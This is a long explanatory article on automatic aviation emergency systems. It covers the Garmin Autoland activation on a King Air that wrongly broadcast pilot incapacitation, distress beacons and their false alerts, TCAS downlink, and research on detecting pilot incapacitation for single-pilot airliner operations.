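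The recordings of the tower frequency contain no human voice from the King Air, and the crew was on 121.5. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard the automatic broadcasts a couple of times, then heard a pilot, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. The pilot made only a couple of calls.

Max Trescott, an aviation journalist, was flying nearby in another aircraft with Autoland and recorded some of the exchange. According to Niles, in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions*, the recording shows that the crew could not switch from the emergency frequency, 121.5, to the controllers' frequencies. The crew didn't understand why until another pilot on 121.5 told them, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland." AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*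 quotes the line and calls the locked radios "a small roadblock" to the pilots taking part in their own emergency.

The tower had no radio contact with the aircraft, but "nordo" (no radio) was misleading because the aircraft's radios worked. It isn't clear whether the tower ever learned that a pilot was talking on 121.5.

### The operator, the FAA and Garmin

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, published its explanation two days later. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the systems engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low, and that the pilots then decided to leave them on because of cloud, mountains, active icing, an unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. He said the pilots acted under their emergency authority in 14 CFR 91.3, watched the system throughout and were ready to take over. Townsley called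 reports of incapacitation incorrect and blamed them entirely on the automatic messages.

The first official statements, from the FAA, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and Garmin, did not mention cabin pressure or correct the report that the pilots were incapacitated. The FAA said that the aircraft had landed safely "after the pilot lost communication with air traffic control" and that it was investigating, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. The NTSB, which investigates American accidents, was still collecting information to decide whether the event qualified for an investigation. Garmin confirmed an activation and a successful landing, and promised details at an appropriate time.

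The FAA's wording suggests that the crew lost contact before Autoland took over. The order could easily have been the reverse, because Autoland itself takes the crew off the controller's frequency. *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* (Daleo) cites a CBS Colorado report that the pilot had told air traffic control about a pressurisation problem shortly after take-off. If so, controllers received a correct explanation before Autoland reported the pilots incapacitated, but the automatic report was the one that spread.

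Buffalo River's account also leaves unclear how Autoland was activated. According to King Air Magazine, Autoland activates after a pressure loss only once the aircraft has levelled at 15,000 feet and the crew has done nothing for a minute. The tracking data show N479BR level at 18,000 feet. Aircraft manufacturers can programme a different altitude, which may explain the difference, or somebody may have pressed the Autoland button. Either way, the crew could have stopped Autoland at the start or at any later point in the flight.

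The pilots had not spoken publicly when AvBrief published its editorial, which describes opinion as evenly divided on whether they should have switched Autoland off once their masks were on. Franklin's explainer for EASA supports the critics, advising against using the system when the pilot is fully capable of landing. Garmin's documents are less strict. Garmin (2025) presents Autoland as a system for emergencies in which "the crew can no longer perform their duties", but adds that pilots as well as passengers may press the button. Its *Autonomí Autonomous Safety-enhancing Technologies* page leaves deactivation to the pilot's discretion. Given these documents, leaving Autoland on was a defensible choice, especially over mountains in icing cloud with an unexplained fault.

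A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, a report for AVweb, argued more specifically that a crew flying by hand could have descended almost at once to thicker air, because the ground falls away to the west and north-west of Aspen. Autoland instead crossed the mountains at 18,000 feet with an unpressurised cabin. That route would be reasonable for an unconscious pilot in a working aircraft, but it is much less suitable after a pressure failure, and the crew had to rely on their masks for oxygen.

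Neither the FAA nor the NTSB appears to have published findings since, and Garmin does not seem to have announced any change to the messages or the radio lock. Garmin has kept adding Autoland to aircraft, including new business jets in 2026. In mid-October 2026, Daleo (2026) still counted only this one activation in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* and wrote that the system had passed it "with flying colors", which is true of the landing itself.

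### An inference broadcast as a fact

The system had measured a loss of cabin pressure and detected that nobody had cancelled. It broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated, which was a guess to explain those two facts, and left out the facts themselves. Because it stated the guess as flatly as the runway number, the controller could not tell which parts of the message were measurements and which part was a guess.

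Most crews who are awake and want to fly the aircraft themselves will touch something during the minute after the descent. If nobody does, it is reasonable to infer incapacitation, especially after a pressure loss. But the inference fails for a crew that is awake and wants the system to carry on, and Garmin's documents allow pilots to use it that way. The wording of the message suits a slightly narrower system, one that runs only when nobody can fly.

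The false part of the message probably did little harm that day. The airport would have closed anyway, because an aircraft under Autoland stops on the runway. British controllers would have sent for medical help even without the word "incapacitation", since the Civil Aviation Authority tells them to assume a medical emergency whenever the system activates. The clearest damage was to the public record, because early news reports said the pilots could not fly.

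A mistaken report of incapacitation could matter more on another flight. The pilot in command has the final say over where the aircraft goes, but a controller who hears that the pilot is incapacitated will reasonably stop asking the pilot for decisions. If someone then speaks on 121.5, the controller may assume it is a passenger, because the push-to-talk arrangement is meant for passengers. A conscious crew might want lower terrain or a different runway, or might be about to cancel Autoland and fly somewhere else. The controller could meanwhile be clearing the airspace around an airport the crew no longer wants.

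### Two ways to correct it

A crew in this position can cancel Autoland and call the controller on the normal frequency, which takes one press and a few seconds. But they would be giving up the automatic landing just to correct the report that they were incapacitated. The two pilots would then have to fly the aircraft themselves in cloud and ice, wearing oxygen masks and not knowing what had failed. They could restart Autoland afterwards, but this would set off the Mayday and the other broadcasts again.

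The crew can also speak on 121.5, as this one did. The automatic messages then pause, but they resume with the same wording. Near the airport they go out on the local frequency every 90 seconds, so there was time for about six more in the nine minutes between the first one on the tower frequency and the landing. The crew could have prevented them only by pressing the switch again about every 30 seconds, which is a poor task to give a pilot in an emergency. Even then, the correction would have been on a different frequency from the error.

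Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment most often missed conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected. Something similar apparently happened to N479BR's crew. They accepted an automatic landing, but the system also locked the radio, which they evidently hadn't known it would do, and falsely reported that they were incapacitated. Training is harder than usual here because a real activation creates an in-flight emergency, so even the workshop that installs the system can't test all of it, as Anglisano points out in *Colorado Autoland*. Garmin can demonstrate the system, but few crews will have practised using the radios with Autoland running on their own aircraft.

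### Why it can't wait for permission

None of this means the system should ask the crew first. In 2024 a King Air C90A came down safely only because a passenger landed it after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026). A system that needed that pilot's approval would never have received it. Pilots have only a little more time after a loss of cabin pressure. At 25,000 feet a person without a mask typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to *Autoland in Practice* by BGS, a pilot training school. An approval request would use up part of that time, and an answer given near the end of it would be unreliable.

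A pilot's claim to be fit to fly isn't fully reliable either. One reader who commented on Niles's report noted that people short of oxygen can feel well and confident, and argued that a pilot should not be able to override Autoland easily, even after an accidental activation. Another had listened to recordings of oxygen-starved pilots who thought they were making sense while everyone else heard gibberish. These comments give a reason for the system to continue whatever the crew says, at least until somebody deliberately takes the controls.

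But the system can send a message without the pilot's consent and without guessing at the cause. Three of Garmin's five messages already state no cause. The opening Mayday reports that an emergency landing system is active, the first call on 121.5 gives the airport and runway, and the message after landing reports a disabled aircraft on the runway. Together with a warning that the aircraft will not follow instructions, they would give a controller nearly all the information needed to clear the way. Omitting the cause would mainly remove the prompt to send an ambulance, and "pilot not responding" could provide that prompt instead. That phrase would also be true after an automatic activation, though not always after someone presses the button. Cabin pressure is a simpler case, since the system has already measured it and could broadcast it. Equipment that monitored the pilot's health could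 eventually give the system better grounds for reporting "incapacitation".

A reader of AvBrief's editorial proposed an "I ain't dead yet" button. It would let the automatic landing continue, change the broadcast to report that a pilot is responding, and return control of one radio to the crew. A pilot confused by lack of oxygen might press it by mistake, but the aircraft would still land itself, and the controller would soon hear what state the pilot was in.

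## Older systems that send messages without asking the crew

Airliners have sent messages without a pilot's approval for decades, since before Autoland. Five kinds of automatic message are in regular use.

| Message | What triggers it | Who receives it | What the crew knows | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash beacon signal | Impact forces, or a cockpit switch | Rescue centres, by satellite | A cockpit light shows that it is transmitting | The crew resets the beacon, then calls the rescue service |
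| Distress tracking | Dangerous attitude, speed or height, loss of all engines, or a cockpit switch | The airline, controllers and rescue centres | A cockpit alert | By itself if it started by itself; otherwise the crew stops it |
| Emergency position reports by datalink | The crew sends a Mayday or Pan, or selects emergency mode | Controllers | Nothing about individual reports | The crew switches the mode off or cancels the emergency |
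| Collision-avoidance downlink | The system tells the pilots to climb or descend | Controllers, if their equipment displays it | The instruction, but not whether a controller can see it | It ends shortly after the instruction does |
| Fault and arrival reports | A fault, or sensors on the doors, brakes and landing gear | The airline | That such reports exist | Usually it can't be stopped; the crew or airline corrects it later |

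### Beacons that wait for a crash

An emergency locator transmitter (ELT) is a radio beacon that switches on automatically when a sensor detects the forces of a crash. Satellites of the international Cospas-Sarsat programme pick up the signal and pass it to rescuers. The beacon can't depend on the crew's approval because they may be dead or trapped.

A crew can easily silence a beacon that goes off by mistake. On the models in Air Precision's *ELT96 / ELT97 User's Manual*, a red light shows that the beacon is transmitting and one button resets it. Resetting it doesn't cancel an alert already sent, so ICAO's *Guidance ELTs* tells users to also contact the rescue agency or the nearest Cospas-Sarsat control centre.

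Nearly all beacon alerts are false. According to Cospas-Sarsat (2026), beacons of all types, including those for ships and hikers, produced one real event for every 29 activations in 2024, a false-alert rate of 96.6 percent. Real emergencies made up an even smaller share of US aircraft beacon activations. Knox (2024), in *False Alerts and SARSAT Outreach Analysis*, counts 11,464 activations in 2023, of which 181 were distress. Rescuers confirmed 9,052 as false, and the remaining 2,231 include signals that stopped or that nobody could explain.

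The main cause of false alerts from emergency locator transmitters (ELTs) is testing, often by someone who selects the operating mode instead of the self-test. Hard landings also set the beacons off, according to AINonline's *ELT False Alerts Vastly Outnumber Distress Situations* (2018). Rescuers respond to every activation until they can show that it was false.

Despite false alerts, Cospas-Sarsat data helped rescue 3,211 people in 2024. Rescuers can often rule out a false alert by phoning the beacon's registered owner before launching a helicopter. An automatic message can be wrong most of the time and still be worth sending if the recipient can check it easily.

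### Transmitting before the crash

Crash beacons often fail after an accident because the impact can break the antenna, fire can destroy the beacon, and water blocks the signal. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took almost two years to recover its flight recorders.

ICAO therefore now requires new large aeroplanes in distress to transmit automatically, before any crash. Under the rule in ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, the information they send must let the operator determine their position at least once a minute. The rule took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass over 27,000 kg that received their first individual airworthiness certificate on or after 1 January 2024, so most airliners now flying are exempt.

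The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cospas-Sarsat Emergency Locator Transmitter Distress Tracking Emergency Phase Status* (2025) lists four automatic triggers for these transmitters: unusual attitudes, unusual speeds, ground proximity warnings and loss of thrust on all engines. A 2015 draft of the technical standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Specification for In-Flight Event Detection and Triggering Criteria*, gives example thresholds, including a bank of more than 50 degrees for two seconds, or a climb or descent faster than 9,000 feet per minute for two seconds. A shorter delay catches more accidents but produces more false alarms.

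The draft cites a study in which a small set of such criteria detected every accident and incident in a database of recorded flights. The study also found its criteria could be adjusted to produce almost no nuisance transmissions. Those results came from recorded data. The system in service has had a different problem, described below.

Under EASA's *CS ACNS.E.LAD.210 Normal operation* (2021) and the rules published with it, pilots must get a timely indication of an alert and can start one themselves, but they cannot end one in flight if the system started it automatically. Only the system can do that, after detecting a confirmed return to safe flight. The system also activates if something unlikely in normal operation disables its triggering function, such as the simultaneous loss of independent data sources. These rules are probably meant to stop a disoriented pilot or a hijacker from silencing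 the alert.

The crew seems to have less authority here than with Autoland, which a pilot can cancel with one press, but the difference is tolerable because the message contains so little information. According to ICAO's *Autonomous Distress Tracking of Aircraft in Flight*, the beacon version reports the operator, the aircraft's position and level, and whether a person or the system triggered it. It leaves out the cause, the pilots' health and the destination. A crew that has recovered from a steep bank can tell the controller so by radio without contradicting the beacon's message.

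EASA's *CS ACNS.E.LAD.610 Continuity* (2021) classes an erroneous automatic activation as a major failure condition and the loss of a function as a minor one, because large numbers of false alerts could burden rescue authorities worldwide.

### False alarms from the cockpit switch

Cospas-Sarsat's *Implementación del transmisor de localización de emergencia para seguimiento* (2025) estimated that there were about five false alarms a day worldwide from the new beacons and attributed them mainly to human factors. The numbers are rising. ICAO's *Effort to Reduce ELT(DT) False Notifications* (2026), a paper that the United States presented to a regional meeting, reports that the US control centre received 6,054 notifications between January 2025 and June 2026, or about 11 a day.

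The same paper analysed 310 activations that the US centre had passed to Mexican rescue officials. Someone had triggered 70 percent of them with the cockpit switch, and the aircraft's electronics had triggered 26 percent. Many began at airport gates. The 310 activations generated 48,540 messages, about 157 each.

EASA's *Nuisance Alerts from Distress Tracking Systems* (2025) attributes some nuisance alerts to a habit carried over from older equipment. An older fixed beacon starts transmitting only 50 seconds after activation. Staff who had learned to switch it on briefly during tests did the same with the new type, which transmits almost immediately. The delay had given people time to cancel a transmission, whether or not anyone intended it to. Designers had a good reason to remove it, because an aircraft in a dive may not have 50 seconds.

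Better procedures seem to help. Philippe reports in *ELT(DT) / ADT Non-Distress Activations* that non-distress activations fell in France, especially on final assembly lines, after the authorities collected data on each one and looked for its cause with manufacturers. Requiring a pilot's consent would not have prevented the alerts from the cockpit switch or the hijack code at Schiphol.

### How rescue services filter the alerts

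ICAO's guidance treats an automatic activation as a "notification", which does not by itself require anyone to alert rescuers. The airline learns of the activation through a shared database, then checks with the crew by voice or datalink, or looks at flight-tracking data. If the airline cannot tell whether the alert is real, it must treat it as real. It then tells controllers, who decide whether to involve the rescue centre.

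Beacons that use Cospas-Sarsat skip part of this filter, since they also alert rescue centres directly. In a bulletin that applied until March 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard told its centres to initially treat these alerts as being in the "alert" phase, one step below distress. Staff were to ask air traffic control whether it was in contact with the aircraft. If the position was not moving, they were to check whether the beacon was at a major airport maintenance facility.

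The Coast Guard also limited the number of messages. A beacon transmits about 150 times in its first hour, but a rescue centre receives about a dozen messages, seven in the first 30 seconds and then one every ten minutes. Cospas-Sarsat is designing two-way beacons that would let rescuers ask the user what has happened.

### What share of alerts would be real?

Even a reliable trigger produces mostly false alerts if real emergencies are rare. If r is the rate of real emergencies, d the share of them that the system detects, and f the rate of false triggers, then:

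share of alerts that are real = (d × r) ÷ (d × r + f)

The example below covers only automatic triggers, not the cockpit switch. It assumes one real emergency per million flight hours and a system that detects every one. The first false-trigger rate is the usual certification ceiling for a major failure on a large aeroplane, about one per 100,000 flight hours. The other two rates are assumptions.

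| False triggers | False alerts in 10 million hours | Real alerts in 10 million hours | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 100 | 10 | 10 ÷ 110 = 9% |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 10 | 10 | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1 | 10 | 10 ÷ 11 = 91% |

A system that raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours is very reliable by most standards, yet ten of every eleven alerts it sends would be false. If real emergencies were ten times rarer, the share of real alerts in the first row would fall to about 1 percent.

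Diversions are much more common. At the earlier estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent of flights, about 25 flights in 10,000 divert. If an assistant wrongly announced a diversion on one flight in 10,000, 25 of its 26 announcements, or 96 percent, would concern flights that really were diverting. So the rarity of diversions is a weak objection to announcing them automatically. The larger problem is the choice of airport, as the HARVIS trials showed.

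### Reports that follow a pilot's decision

The position reports that follow a datalink Mayday are easier to justify because a pilot has declared the emergency. But a pilot who selects emergency mode by accident may not notice the reports, and the controller then has to ask whether the emergency is real.

These reports use ADS-C, which also works in normal flight. The ground system sets up a "contract" specifying what the aircraft should report and when, and pilots do not approve each report. A contract can include the next waypoints in the flight management system. The aircraft then automatically reports where it is expected to go, but it is repeating a route the pilots have loaded.

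A contract can also provide for a report when the aircraft strays a set distance from its route. If a crew diverts over the ocean without telling anyone, this report may alert the controller, who then has to ask where the aircraft is going.

### Faults and arrival times

Aircraft also send routine messages to their airlines. Sensors on the doors, brakes and landing gear record when the aircraft leaves the gate, takes off, lands and parks, and the datalink sends the times. Onboard computers report faults so that mechanics can have parts ready. *Triggered Transmission of Flight Data*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes this kind of automatic transmission as well established.

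Pilots don't see every fault that the computers report. On Airbus aircraft, for example, some minor faults don't appear on the warning display during flight. This rarely causes trouble because the airline uses the reports to plan repairs, and a wrong report may send a mechanic to the gate unnecessarily. Flight 447 sent 24 maintenance messages in its last few minutes, several of them about its airspeed measurements. The messages gave investigators an early clue to the accident, but the system was meant for planning maintenance and did not raise a distress alert.

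An automatic "diverting to A" message to the airline would use the same channel but have much larger consequences, because staff might start moving crews, passengers and fuel.

### Collision-avoidance instructions

The closest precedent for a diversion message comes from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. When two aircraft get dangerously close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb to one crew and an instruction to descend to the other. Pilots must follow these instructions, called resolution advisories, even against a controller's instruction, and must tell the controller as soon as they have time. Controllers who know about an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

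Controllers may not know what instructions the collision avoidance system TCAS has given pilots, which can be dangerous. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

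The transponder can automatically send the advisory to a suitable ground radar, so a controller's screen could show it. In the German investigators' timeline, TCAS issued the advisories 36 seconds before the collision. The controller repeated the instruction to descend about seven seconds later, and the 757's crew reported their TCAS descent about 16 seconds after that. Radars typically update every 4 to 12 seconds, so a downlink would probably have reached the controller before the crew's report, but it might have arrived after the repeated instruction.

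EUROCONTROL studied the idea in the years after the accident, through a feasibility project called FARADS and controller simulations called RADE. The main argument for the downlink was that pilots' reports are often late or incomplete, and a controller who sees the advisory early is less likely to contradict it. Simulations can show how controllers use such a display, but collisions are too rare for simulations to show how many it would prevent.

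The main objection is that a controller who sees an advisory on the screen but has heard nothing from the pilot can't be sure which of them is responsible for separating the aircraft. The controller's responsibility ends when the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or when the pilot reports one. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, has opposed the downlink partly because of this uncertainty. Some air traffic services now display advisories and others do not.

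The downlink reports the advisory TCAS gave the pilots, which may differ from what they are doing. At Überlingen, the controller's screen would have shown "climb" for the Tupolev while it was descending. The message would have been accurate, but a controller who read it as the crew's plan would have been wrong.

### A measured state and an intention

Most of these automatic messages report sensor measurements, such as an impact, a bank angle, a position or an open door. The recipient can check them against radar, tracking data or a call to the crew. The TCAS downlink reports an instruction that the system has given. The ADS-C route report comes closest to reporting an intention, and it can do so only because the crew has already entered the route.

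"Diverting to A", in the sixth minute of the storm case, is a different kind of message because no sensor can detect which airport the captain will choose, and the captain has not chosen yet. Radar can't confirm it either, because the aircraft is still circling.

The assistant could still tell the controller, without guessing, that the aircraft is holding, has 64 minutes of fuel and can reach A or B with its reserve intact. Even this report needs careful wording, because a busy controller might take the first airport named as the plan.

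## What the system should do when the pilot does not answer

So far, the captain in the storm case has been busy but awake and well. A pilot who is asleep, ill or confused can't approve or veto anything, so the system has to determine why it has received no answer. Autoland relies largely on timers, and in December 2025 it reported two conscious pilots as incapacitated. Manufacturers who want airliners to cruise with one pilot at the controls need a better method, because that pilot may be alone for two hours or more.

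### How often pilots become incapacitated

ICAO defines incapacitation as any loss of medical fitness likely to endanger the flight. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), a study for EASA, describes it as total or partial, and obvious or subtle. An epileptic seizure is total and obvious. A slight shortage of oxygen is partial and much harder to spot, because the pilot may keep talking and pressing buttons while making poor decisions.

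Their figures for how often pilots become incapacitated in flight vary widely. They put medical incapacitation at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours in one chapter and up to 0.45 per ten million in another. The 6,300 pilots they surveyed through European airlines and unions reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 10,000 hours, a rate more than 200 times the higher medical figure.

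The survey rate is probably inflated. Pilots with an incident to report were more likely to finish the questionnaire, and a few extreme answers raise the average (one pilot's answer came to 13 takeovers a year). Respondents also counted fatigue, which they mentioned more often than any illness. A monitor in an airliner would therefore have to handle tired pilots often and dying pilots very rarely.

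How good the monitor has to be depends on whether a sleeping pilot counts as incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as a major failure condition, which must occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If that limit applies to incapacitations that nobody notices, sudden illness is already rare enough that a monitor that never worked would meet it. At the survey's rate, the monitor would have to catch 90 percent of cases. Regulators need to decide whether sleep counts before they can use the limit to set a detection rate.

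### Timers, sensors and response checks

The simplest monitors track whether the pilot is using the controls. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks switch presses and microphone use, and displays "PILOT RESPONSE" if it detects neither for a set time. In the early 2000s, Airbus worked on a similar device that showed a visual alert and sounded an alarm a minute later. A trial with 28 pilots found that their inputs alone were not enough to judge alertness, and that the device might also need to measure eye movements. In cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time.

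Eye trackers measure how long the eyelids stay closed and where the pilot is looking. Sunglasses, changing light and naturally droopy eyelids can all interfere, and a fixed camera can't see the eyes when the pilot turns away. Heart sensors work best on the chest, where pilots least want to wear them. Wrist sensors are less accurate, and both need a resting baseline of about five minutes. Skin sensors measure changes in electrical conductivity as the pilot's arousal changes, so they could register alarm without showing whether the pilot is coping.

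Any of these sensors will raise many false alarms if designers make it sensitive. If they make it cautious, Rutten and colleagues write, a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the sensor can reliably report it. European data protection law may also prevent airlines from monitoring vital signs at all.

A response check requires the pilot to do something, and works like the dead man's switch on trains. The driver has to operate the switch regularly, or a warning comes on and then the train brakes. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the switch stayed activated although the driver was incapacitated. Drivers can also learn to operate a switch without thinking, and a drowsy pilot might answer a check the same way.

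The usual benchmark for detecting incapacitation is the pilot in the next seat. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A colleague can notice pallor, sweating and odd remarks, and can ask about them. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit.

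### Pilots who look alike to a sensor

The table shows the signals each method would probably detect from five pilots. Only the sleeping pilot and the one short of oxygen are incapacitated.

| Pilot's real condition | Inactivity timer | Eye camera | Heart or skin sensor | Response check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | No inputs | Eyes closed, unless sunglasses hide them | Calm | No answer |
| Absorbed in a paper checklist | No inputs | Eyes open, looking down | Normal or raised | Late answer |
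| Startled by a loud bang | No inputs, or a burst of them | Eyes open, staring | Raised | Late answer |
| Well, wearing an oxygen mask and letting the autopilot fly | No inputs | Mask or goggles may hide the face | Raised | Answers if the button is in reach |
| Confused by lack of oxygen | Inputs, some of them wrong | Eyes open | Raised | May answer at once |

The confused pilot could pass every test, and the healthy pilot in the mask could fail most of them. Combining sensors helps detect sleep but does little to detect confusion, which a colleague usually notices by talking to the pilot. Airlines already teach crews the "two communication rule", under which a pilot should strongly suspect incapacitation when a colleague does not respond appropriately to two spoken messages.

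### An escalation ladder

The uncertainty is a good reason to escalate in steps, starting with those that are easy to undo. The steps below combine features of existing monitors with lessons from the King Air flight. They assume an airliner cruising on autopilot with one pilot at the controls and the other resting. The times are invented.

| Step | Time | What the system does | What the ground hears | How the pilot stops it |
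|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0:00 | Shows a message asking for a key press | Nothing | Any key press or radio call |
| Louder prompt | 0:30 | Adds a chime and a voice, and asks for the current altitude | Nothing | A correct answer |
| Limited takeover | 1:30 | Wakes the other pilot, calls the cabin crew and prepares a diversion without starting it | Nothing | A correct answer, after which the system lists everything it did |
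| Message to the ground | 3:00 | Keeps to the cleared route | Pilot not responding, autopilot on, no diversion chosen | A correct answer, followed by a correction to everyone who got the message |
| Full takeover | Depends on the emergency | Chooses an airport, flies there and lands | Airport, runway and landing time | Either pilot takes the controls |

The system waits half a minute before the louder prompt because a startled pilot usually takes about 20 seconds to recover. It asks about altitude because a pilot can press a key by reflex. It messages the ground before taking over fully so that a controller or the airline can call the cockpit and check whether anyone responds to a human voice. The message reports what the system has measured but not the cause.

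The last step can't run on a fixed timer. In the storm case, airport A stays within reach until minute 20. If the captain stops responding at minute 6, the ground hears at minute 9. Waiting until minute 20 would give the other pilot the best chance to take charge, but a captain having a heart attack should not have to wait that long. Once the cabin crew or the other pilot confirms that the captain is ill, the system should start the diversion at once unless the other pilot takes over.

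After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot without a mask has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the louder prompt in this ladder would come too late. The aircraft should start descending before it prompts the pilot for a response. Airbus, Dassault and Garmin already sell autopilots that can do this.

Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem quickly either. People think slowly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes. EASA's guidance on cockpit naps advises 20 minutes of recovery before a pilot takes control. In the storm case, the ladder wakes the second pilot at minute 7.5, so the recovery would end at minute 27.5. A is out of reach by then, so either a groggy pilot or the software has to choose the airport.

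Standing permission is one way around this problem. The *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) recommends that crews discuss alternate airports and their weather in a briefing before one pilot goes to rest. In the same briefing, the pilots could agree where the aircraft should go if the one at the controls stops responding. The weather may have changed by the time the system acts, but it would still be following a choice the captain made while well, and the woken pilot would only have to confirm a familiar plan.

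### Handing control back

The system could cause an accident by returning control to the wrong person or by refusing it to the right one. An assistant that flies, navigates and talks probably needs different rules for each job.

The flight controls should yield immediately to a pilot who deliberately takes them. MCAS showed how dangerous it is when pilots have to fight software that is acting on a false reading, and a monitor will sometimes mistake a healthy pilot for an incapacitated one. Yielding also lets a confused pilot take over. Anyone else in the cockpit can object, but if the pilot is alone, the system could keep watching for illogical inputs and restart the escalation ladder.

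The system can wait a few seconds longer before returning authority over messages to the pilot. Before the system withdraws "pilot not responding", the pilot should answer a question that needs some thought, such as which airport the aircraft is now heading for. This also tells the pilot about the diversion, which a crew returning to a busy cockpit might otherwise miss. The system then sends the correction on every channel that carried the first message and returns the radios to the pilot on their previous frequencies.

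A woken pilot needs a briefing as well as a test. In the simulator trials for EASA, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Most participants also struggled to keep to a fixed recovery time, and thought it unrealistic for a captain to stay out of an emergency. If a rule barred groggy captains from the controls for 20 minutes, they would probably break it the first time it applied in an emergency. Letting the captain advise and approve while the autopilot flies seems easier to enforce.

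### DARWIN, AIR-DA and FOCUS

DARWIN, an EU-funded project led by Honeywell that ran from June 2023 to May 2026, has come closest to flying a system that escalates in steps like these. According to CORDIS, its software includes a Pilot State Monitor, which detects drowsiness, sleep and obvious incapacitation, and a Task Load Monitor, which estimates present and future workload along the route.

Four test pilots made four flights with DARWIN's AI co-pilot in a small Pipistrel aircraft near Gorizia, Italy, in May 2025. When a pilot acted drowsy, the system gave several levels of alert and took over tasks step by step. When a pilot acted incapacitated, it began an emergency automatic landing. Its calls to air traffic control came during a passenger's medical emergency, when the pilot was well, and DLR doesn't say whether the pilot approved each call.

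DLR's *DARWIN* reports that the flights confirmed the system's ability to reduce workload, but gives no figures. Four flights were also too few to measure the error rate of a monitor for rare events. The pilots were pretending to be incapacitated. They could shut their eyes or let go of the controls, but couldn't produce the irregular heartbeat or muddled thinking of a real illness, so the trials tested the response to incapacitation much better than its detection.

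The JARVIS project's simulator study of AIR-DA had a stronger design, because each of the 21 pilots flew three situations both with and without the assistant. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio exchange with controllers and helped with instructions and clearances. It supported decisions in cruise and then helped prepare the arrival. According to CORDIS, the researchers also measured workload and situational awareness. Once published, the results should show whether the assistant helps a pilot who is paying attention, but not how it should treat one who isn't.

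FOCUS, an assistant from the HAIKU project, is designed for a single pilot who is startled but not incapacitated. When a sudden event disrupts the pilot's thinking, it directs them to the instruments they need to resolve the emergency, and the pilot stays in charge throughout. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* described HAIKU's assistants in 2025 as relatively early in design but advanced enough for simulations with licensed pilots. FOCUS is a useful alternative to the early steps of an escalation ladder, because a startled pilot needs help for 20 seconds and doesn't need anyone to take control of the aircraft.

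### The job of the second pilot

An airliner today has a second pilot who notices when the first stops making sense. EU rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on any commercial flight with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly parts of the cruise alone while the other rests, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly alone from take-off to landing.

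*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American records from 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a lone pilot who recovered and landed was less likely to enter the records, and none of those aircraft had an automatic landing system like Garmin's. A second pilot does not help if the same cause disables both, as when a Helios Airways flight lost cabin pressure in 2005.

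EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and partners to find out whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. They reviewed research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In their final report, published in June 2025, they concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Rutten and colleagues found that no available equipment detects incapacitation as well as a second pilot, especially when it is partial or subtle, so detection would probably come later than it does now. They also found no technical or procedural substitute for one pilot checking another's work. A pilot alone also can't go to the toilet. The average gap between visits is a little over two hours, and the planned solo periods in the simulator trials lasted up to two and a half.

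Solo flying also made it harder to stay alert. In one experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

In one simulator case, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport while handling a passenger's medical emergency. The mistake became clear only when the second pilot returned and they worked through FOR-DEC together. An assistant that waited for the first pilot's approval would have sent the wrong airport to the controller with full consent.

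The study has limits that both sides tend to overlook. Few pilots took part in the experiments, and the researchers could not judge the systems manufacturers were designing because the manufacturers did not share the details. In one test, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal flight, but the resting pilot was already awake when the fire started. The researchers could not show that solo flying would be as safe as flying with current cockpits, but they did not measure how much less safe it would be.

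### The dispute over smaller crews

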